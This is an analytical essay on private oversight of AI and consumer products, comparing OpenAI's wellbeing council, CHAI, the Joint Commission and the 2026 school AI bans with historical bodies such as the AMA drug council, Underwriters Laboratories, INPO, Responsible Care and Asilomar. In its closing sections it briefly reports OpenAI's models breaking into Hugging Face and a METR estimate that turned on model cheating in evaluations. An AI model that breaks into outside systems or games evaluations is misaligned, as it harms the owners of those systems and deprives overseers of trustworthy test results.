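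Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council opposed the plan unanimously. Its members warned that users might become emotionally dependent and that minors would get access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One feared a "sexy suicide coach". In January 2026 OpenAI told the council it was going ahead anyway, and the members were "furious", according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*.

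In March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. Its age checks had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode"*. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that rate would misclassify

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

of them. The models also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out. Some investors asked why the company should risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had just listed them for investors among its main business risks.

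The council had made its case months earlier and lost, so its advice was clearly not enough by itself. It was right about minors, though, and its warning may have carried more weight once the test results and investors supported it. OpenAI could also give up the product without losing much. The council has found it easier to get features added than to get them blocked. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI credits its members with helping to develop a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

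### The Coalition for Health AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health tools. It must authorise software that counts as a medical device, such as many programs that look for tumours in scans, before the maker can sell it. Software that writes up a doctor's notes or handles appointments mostly falls outside those rules. In October 2026, when hospitals sent it advice, the FDA was still considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

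In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a consortium of hospitals, technology companies and other organisations, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test AI products before hospitals bought them. CHAI wanted about 30 laboratories, spread across the country to reflect its different populations. This was sensible because a program that predicts heart failure well at one hospital may do badly at another where the patients are older or poorer.

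CHAI never built the network of laboratories. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that at an October 2024 meeting, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. He now says the idea collapsed early in 2025 because hospitals cared more about monitoring tools they already used. One rich hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

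The closest CHAI came was a partnership with the company BeeKeeper AI in May 2025. Two medical schools supplied patient data, and BeeKeeper ran different companies' heart failure algorithms on it inside a secure system that kept the patients' records from the developers.

Some politicians and officials objected that CHAI would let large companies control who could enter the market. Republican members of Congress complained in 2024 about the role of Google and Microsoft, and two federal health officials left CHAI's board that July. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. He and the head of the FDA wrote that the government would not let any private group act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator".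 Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary. Amazon and Microsoft then left, although Anderson says no hospital did.

CHAI had already given up the laboratories before this attack, though the earlier hostility probably contributed to that decision. The objection was partly fair, since a start-up might well have struggled to sell a product that a laboratory backed by its largest competitors had rejected. Some start-ups also share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, which is an awkward arrangement for a body that sets standards. But small companies could have had seats on the board, and stopping the scheme left hospitals to test products themselves.

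CHAI has since moved towards advising on how to manage AI. In August 2026 it set up a group to write guides on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, as Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*.

### What buyers can demand

CHAI gained a way to influence hospitals by working with the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor. The two published joint recommendations on local testing, monitoring and other subjects in September 2025, according to AHA News' *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises the advice as saying that a hospital should ask a seller for data on bias, test the product on its own patients and repeat the checks after it goes into use. A seller without data on bias could lose the sale, even though no law requires it to collect any.

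In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a certificate for hospitals that manage AI responsibly, and CHAI wrote guides to help them earn it. New Jersey's Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certificate covers how a hospital makes decisions, not the products it buys. A certified hospital could therefore still use a poor product.

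The certificate is also voluntary. Ordinary accreditation has far more force, because it is one of the main ways hospitals qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The Joint Commission (2025) said its partnership with CHAI would bring guidance to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations. If the commission made local testing a condition of accreditation, most makers of hospital AI would have to cooperate. Hospitals would object to the cost, with some reason, given how much the rich hospital was already paying to oversee a few models.

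Liability could push hospitals to follow the advice sooner. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *AI Governance in Health Care*, calls the joint guidance a "new standard of care", the legal term for what a careful professional would do. If courts agreed, a patient could argue that a hospital was negligent for skipping local tests, and the hospital's insurer might charge more or require the tests. This is a lawyer's prediction, not yet a ruling. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding.

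App stores can act quickly on an expert body's findings, without a new law or court case. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research nonprofit, reported that Apple and Google were offering dozens of apps that could make fake nude pictures of real people. Within days, Apple removed 28 of them and Google suspended several. The stores already had rules against such content, so the researchers only had to show that the apps broke them. Apple and Google are less willing to act against a large company. That same month, they kept X and Grok available after three US senators asked them to remove both apps over sexualised images.

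### The school restrictions of September 2026

School districts are among the largest buyers of software for children. On 2 September 2026, New York City banned AI tools for one school year for students up to eighth grade (about age 14). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). High schools may use a limited set of approved tools. The same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

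The record suggests that parents and teachers drove these decisions. If expert evidence had driven them, one would expect a new finding shortly beforehand, or at least officials who relied on one. In March, New York proposed leaving most decisions about student use to individual teachers. After months of protest, the schools chancellor admitted the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. A coalition of teachers, students and parents had been campaigning for a complete moratorium. In Los Angeles, the announcement surprised even some district officials.

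Expert warnings may still have influenced the campaigners. One New York teacher mentioned the teenage mental health crisis and people's use of chatbots as free therapy. Common Sense Media had reported something similar the previous November. The group's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens came a month too late to have had any influence. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, describes the bans as part of a wider worry about overreliance on technology in schools.

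The evidence on learning was also too thin to require a ban or rule one out. Education Week reported in November that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in a Stanford review could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A temporary ban is a defensible response to this uncertainty, especially for young children. The new restrictions may not last, since both districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its launch in late 2022 and softened their positions within a year.

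The districts now have until next summer to write longer-term rules. The New York coalition complains that the current policy has no measures for evaluating the tools it allows, and a body like Common Sense Media could supply those measures. If the district then refused to buy any product that failed the evaluation, companies would have to meet an outside standard before selling to the largest school system in the country.

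## How private expert bodies have controlled products in other industries

A school district that bought only tested products would be following an old practice. American doctors, insurers, power companies, chemical manufacturers and biologists have all tried to control dangerous products or research before the law did, or alongside it. Some of their schemes lasted for decades, and one may have led its members to pollute more.

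### Doctors and drug advertising

In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of American doctors, set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to judge medicines. The federal law of 1906 did little about drugs that didn't work. According to the chronology *Time Line*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the law covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not false promises of a cure. Congress banned fraudulent promises the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

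The Council's power came from the AMA's journal. Simmons (1905) described it in *Letter from Chicago* as technically an advisory committee on the journal's advertising pages, which he controlled as editor. A company that wanted to advertise in the journal had to satisfy the Council's 15 members, who included two federal officials. The Council also published an annual book of approved drugs and judged widely sold drugs whether or not the manufacturer had asked.

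*The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (Puckner, 1919), written by the Council's secretary, explains the ten rules. A manufacturer had to disclose what was in the drug and show how a chemist could check it. It could not exaggerate the drug's benefits, give an old drug a fanciful new name or, with a few exceptions, advertise to the public. The advertising rule made approval expensive, since a company had to give up the public market to reach doctors. If a drug failed, the Council told the manufacturer why and published a critical report only if the company would not or could not fix the problem. Approval usually lasted three years, after which the Council reviewed the drug again.

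Other journals copied the arrangement. By 1907 the Michigan medical society's journal refused advertisements for drugs the Council had rejected, though *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused the journal of breaking its own rule. A Californian journal told doctors to be suspicious of any drug not on the list. *Look for the Union Label* (1907) called this a boycott and described some of the Council's demands as "inane and unjust". Federal officials made similar criticisms of the Coalition for Health AI in 2025.

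The Council changed what manufacturers disclosed. Puckner recalled that companies had once published chemical formulas that a chemist could see at a glance were impossible, and that by 1919 they had mostly stopped. But some had become more careful but not more honest. The makers of Venarsen, an arsenic drug, published an accurate but incomplete description that hid the fact that the arsenic was in a notoriously inactive form. Some doctors injected it thinking it resembled Salvarsan, an effective treatment for syphilis. Puckner also noticed that fewer labels broke the rule against listing diseases, but he couldn't say whether this was because manufacturers realized doctors would resent being told how to treat patients or because of the 1912 law.

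He acknowledged the Council's limits. It published one report on each bad drug, while the company's advertisements and travelling salesmen praised the drug again and again. For every dollar spent on rational medicine, he wrote, companies spent thousands promoting harmful drugs.

The Council could not keep an unapproved drug off the market either. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people, many of them children. The Council had not approved it, and the manufacturer did not need approval to sell it. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. It did not require proof that they worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of European babies.

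A later government review gives some idea of what the private system had missed. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine about 4,000 drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective, or

1,051 ÷ 3,443 ≈ 31%

This measures the whole market rather than the Council's judgment, because the review also covered drugs the Council had rejected or never seen, and drugs sold after its approval programme ended in 1955. Still, FDA's *The History of Drug Regulation* credits the AMA with controlling "a substantial part of the drug marketplace", and people bought a great many useless drugs in that market.

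The AMA also had a conflict of interest that grew with the industry. In *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, Fishbein boasted that manufacturers paid nothing to have their products examined because the AMA's publications covered the cost. But those publications sold advertising, so the AMA lost money whenever it turned a drug down. *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, an exhibition by CSTS, a tobacco research centre at the University of Alabama, describes how drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's work after Fishbein succeeded Simmons in 1924. The AMA's journal also carried cigarette advertisements for more than 25 years.

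The AMA gave up the approval programme in 1955, and by 1963 its periodicals were earning $10.1 million a year from advertisements, according to Ruge's *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*. It continued to evaluate drugs through a successor, the Council on Drugs, which it abolished in 1972. Science for the People's *M.D.s in the Drug Industry's Pocket* (1976), a hostile article by medical and nursing students, quotes the council's former chairman as saying that the AMA abolished it because it had refused to let drug companies review its ratings. That is one side's account, but advertising income did give the AMA an incentive to please drug companies.

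AI today resembles the drug trade of 1905 in that buyers can't judge the product and the law mostly requires disclosure. But the American Medical Association owned the journal where drug companies most needed to advertise, and no AI expert body owns anything similar.

### Insurers and electrical goods

Fire insurers had a more reliable incentive to judge products accurately, since they paid when a product burned down a building. In 1893 they sent an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year, he used their money to open a small testing laboratory in Chicago. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark now appears on most electrical products in American homes.

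UL writes a standard for a type of product and tests samples against it. If the samples pass, the manufacturer can use the UL mark, and UL inspectors then make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the product hasn't changed. A manufacturer that changes the design without approval can lose the mark. UL charges manufacturers for this work, so it has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. For a long time, though, the insurers that backed UL had good reason to object if it became lenient.

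The UL mark is voluntary under federal law, but selling without it is hard because regulators and retailers enforce UL's judgments. Local electrical codes usually require equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved, and the federal workplace safety agency requires the same for most electrical equipment at work. Big retailers often refuse products that have no mark.

UL, Amazon and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission changed hoverboards within about eight months. The batteries in these self-balancing scooters began catching fire in 2015, and Amazon took many hoverboards off its site that December. UL had a safety standard for their electrical systems ready early in 2016. In February the Commission, which had counted 52 fires in under three months, told manufacturers and retailers that it would treat boards that didn't meet the standard as defective. Companies recalled about half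 a million boards that July. The Commission's threat probably accounted for much of the change.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many fires Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has prevented, because building codes, wiring and fire services improved over the same decades. Its mistakes are easier to find, such as its approval of the aluminium wiring that builders put in many American houses from about 1965. A survey for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission later found that houses wired with it before 1972 were 55 times more likely than copper-wired ones to have a connection reach dangerous temperatures. The wire had passed the tests, but its connections loosened over years of use.

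Manufacturers could also cheat. A New Jersey court found in 2002 that Federal Pacific Electric had knowingly sold circuit breakers without testing them to the UL standard marked on their labels. AI auditors call this danger the Volkswagen problem, and it arose here even though circuit breakers are far simpler to test than frontier models.

Unlike an AI model, a toaster behaves in only a few ways and stays the same after it leaves the factory. UL recognised the same difference when it moved into self-driving vehicles. Its 2020 standard for them, UL 4600, requires the developer to write a structured argument that the vehicle is safe and support it with evidence, which an independent assessor then examines. The standard sets no driving test with a pass mark. An equivalent standard for AI would be closer to an audit than to the certification mark on an appliance.

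### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year the power companies had founded a consortium, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American nuclear operator belongs to it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, stays for around two weeks, watches people work and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but it tells the chief executives one another's grades at a private meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO from the inside for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, thought that embarrassment in front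 of other chief executives was one of its strongest tools.

Financial and legal pressure add to the embarrassment of being criticised by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left within months. The letter had more effect because the plant was already shut and the owner needed the regulator's consent to reopen it.

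| Measure | 1980 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor, per year | About 7 | Fewer than 1 by the late 1990s |
| Share of maximum possible output produced | About 56% | About 90% since the early 2000s |

These are large improvements, but they don't show how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there was no comparison group, and the regulator tightened its own rules after the same accident. Operators also earned more from a plant that ran without interruption. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO's inspections and the regulator had missed the damage.

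METR's work inside Anthropic resembles an INPO visit in that both put outsiders among the staff long enough to see how people really work. But in 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies selling electricity at regulated prices, so one company lost nothing by showing another how it ran a plant, whereas AI developers sell competing products to the same customers. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed a version of INPO for offshore drilling but worried that oil companies, unlike nuclear operators, compete and guard their technology.

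### Chemical companies without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and in 1988 the main American trade association made participation a condition of membership.

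The association's members promised to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and handling accidents. They reported their own progress, and no outsider checked it for more than a decade. During the 1990s, the association did not expel anyone for breaking the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the government's register of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by how poisonous they are, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Members started out dirtier than non-members. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

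The most likely explanation is that dirty companies had the most to gain from a good name. They could join, display the logo and change very little, since nobody would punish them. King and Lenox couldn't assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have faced problems that were harder to fix than non-members did. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a similar result. They compared members' plants with similar ones owned by non-members between 1988 and 2001, and estimated in 2013 that joining raised toxic air pollution by about 16%.

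The same two economists found in a separate study that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. Both results could be right, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, which gives managers reason to follow good advice on preventing one, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, voluntary codes may do more to protect model weights, which are very valuable to the company, than to protect the public from harm caused by a chatbot.

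The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced in 2002 that members would need certificates from outside auditors, which was a sensible response to its critics. It reports large falls in members' emissions and injuries, but these figures mostly compare members with their own past rather than with non-members, the comparison that had earlier made the programme look bad. So it is unclear how much certification helped. Members also choose and pay their auditors, the same arrangement that produced such unreliable reports in Gujarat.

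Responsible Care, one of the five cases, is uncomfortably similar to the safety promises AI companies made in 2023 and 2024. It had sincere supporters and published codes, but no penalty for companies that broke them.

### Biologists and federal grants

In 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

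They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. A few experiments had to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university scientist who ignored them could lose the grant that paid for the laboratory.

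The pause seems to have held, which is remarkable because there was no penalty for ignoring the request. The request named particular experiments, the pause was short, and there was little money to be made yet. Genentech, the first important company in the field, did not open until 1976.

Competition almost immediately tested whether researchers would follow the guidelines. In 1977, researchers at the University of California in San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In 1980, Martin Cline of UCLA tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH responded by taking away some of his funding.

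These experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within three years. The lack of any known outbreak or illness from them therefore isn't good evidence that the precautions worked. Asilomar does show that scientists can stop work on a specified list of experiments and turn their own advice into binding conditions if one friendly public agency pays for most of the research.

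In 2017, the Future of Life Institute organised a conference of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The 2017 conference produced 23 principles for AI, but no major funder is known to have made following them a condition of funding. Companies pay for frontier models out of sales and investment, so a government could attach conditions to every academic AI grant and hardly affect the release of these models. The NIH rules on recombinant DNA had the same gap, because private companies could ignore them unless a local government required compliance, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977.

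### The conditions for private control

| Scheme | What producers stood to lose | What the experts could check | Government behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA Council | Advertising to doctors | Ingredients well, benefits less well | Weak until 1938 |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Insurance, shops, building approval | Safety of a sample under test | Local codes, later federal agencies |
| INPO | Cheap insurance, standing with other executives | How staff run a plant | A regulator that could close it |
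| Responsible Care, before certification | Very little | Little, since members reported on themselves | Separate pollution laws |
| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Research grants | Type of experiment and laboratory | The funder itself |

The schemes that changed behaviour could all deprive a producer of something it needed. In most of them, the experts relied on other organisations for this power. An AI expert body would have to do the same, and could turn to insurers, cloud computing companies, app stores and large buyers. Some of these have mixed motives. Amazon could refuse to host a model that failed an outside test, but it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. Insurers have the fewest conflicts of interest, as they did in 1894. At present some simply exclude harm from AI, which protects them but gives developers no standard to meet in order to get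 cover. Hospitals and school districts are better placed, though they can influence only the products sold to them.

An expert body that relies on others to block products has little influence unless it can say clearly which products qualify. Some of the AMA Council's rules were much easier to apply than others. A laboratory could check what a pill contained, but Puckner found it "most difficult" to decide how much exaggeration of its benefits to forgive, and doctors kept sending in sincere but worthless testimonials. AI evaluators face a similar problem. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating, and no expert body could refuse a mark of approval on the basis of such an estimate.

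Some facts about AI, however, can be checked more like the contents of a pill. An auditor can check whether the model on sale is the one that testers saw, whether a known jailbreak still works, whether monitoring covers internal use and whether the weights are properly guarded. A private standard could start with these checks. They would not settle the most important question, whether the model is safe, but the Council also began with ingredients, and that information was useful.

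Nuclear operators police one another partly because each would suffer for another's accident. After Three Mile Island they believed that one more meltdown might end the industry. The law even makes them share the bill, since every reactor owner must contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. A simple calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose there are six companies, each with a 5% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and any accident costs every company $2 billion in lost business and new restrictions. The expected yearly cost to one company of the other five's accidents is

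5 × 0.05 × $2 billion = $500 million

If inspections would halve the other companies' risk of an accident, the company gains $250 million a year and should be willing to pay for them. But if an accident hurts only the company at fault, its rivals gain nothing from preventing it and may even pick up customers when it happens.

AI companies seem to share the penalty for one another's failures only in part. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, OpenAI kept selling its own models, though two weeks later it had to limit the preview of GPT-5.6. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records but did not stop work. The six companies that signed the White House accord may have felt that they shared a danger, or only a political problem. A disaster that people blamed on AI in general would spread the penalty much more widely. INPO and Responsible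 Care both started after disasters of this kind in their own industries.

Bhopal also shows that a shared scare isn't enough, since the chemical industry had one and still built a programme without penalties. INPO's members also faced a regulator whose power they already feared and which paid attention to the same faults. The American government acted quickly against Fable 5, but it applied no published standard that a developer could have met to avoid the order. In the hoverboard case, by contrast, companies knew which standard to follow and what would happen if they didn't. Europe's code of practice is the closest equivalent for AI, because it is backed by a regulator that can fine developers.

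### How chosen cases can mislead

People remember UL and INPO because they lasted. Most private schemes that failed are little known, so a list of survivors can make a feature that many failures also had look like the reason for success. Suppose, again with invented figures, that industries have tried 100 private schemes. Forty controlled something that producers needed, and 10 of those worked. Of the other 60, only one worked. Then 10 of the 11 successes, or 91%, had such control, but a new scheme with the same control would still have only a 25% chance of working.

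In this example, the control would matter a great deal because schemes without it almost always fail, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. The true figures can't be worked out from the five real cases. The evidence from those cases is also weak because only Responsible Care, which looks the worst of the five, has been compared with producers outside the scheme. INPO's record might look less impressive too if someone could compare its members with similar plants that never joined.

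The cases include failures as well as successes, and some allow comparisons within a single scheme, which answers part of this objection. The AMA's power depended on its advertising pages, and it stopped requiring approval while similar companies were still selling similar drugs. The NIH guidelines bound university laboratories but not private ones. These contrasts are better evidence than a list of successes, although other things were changing at the same time.

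A fairer test for AI would start with all the schemes, not just the well-known ones. Researchers could begin with Marchant and Gutierrez's database of soft law programmes, which includes programmes with and without a public means of enforcement. They would need to find out what companies were meant to do under each programme and whether they did it, then compare the programmes that could penalise companies with those that couldn't.
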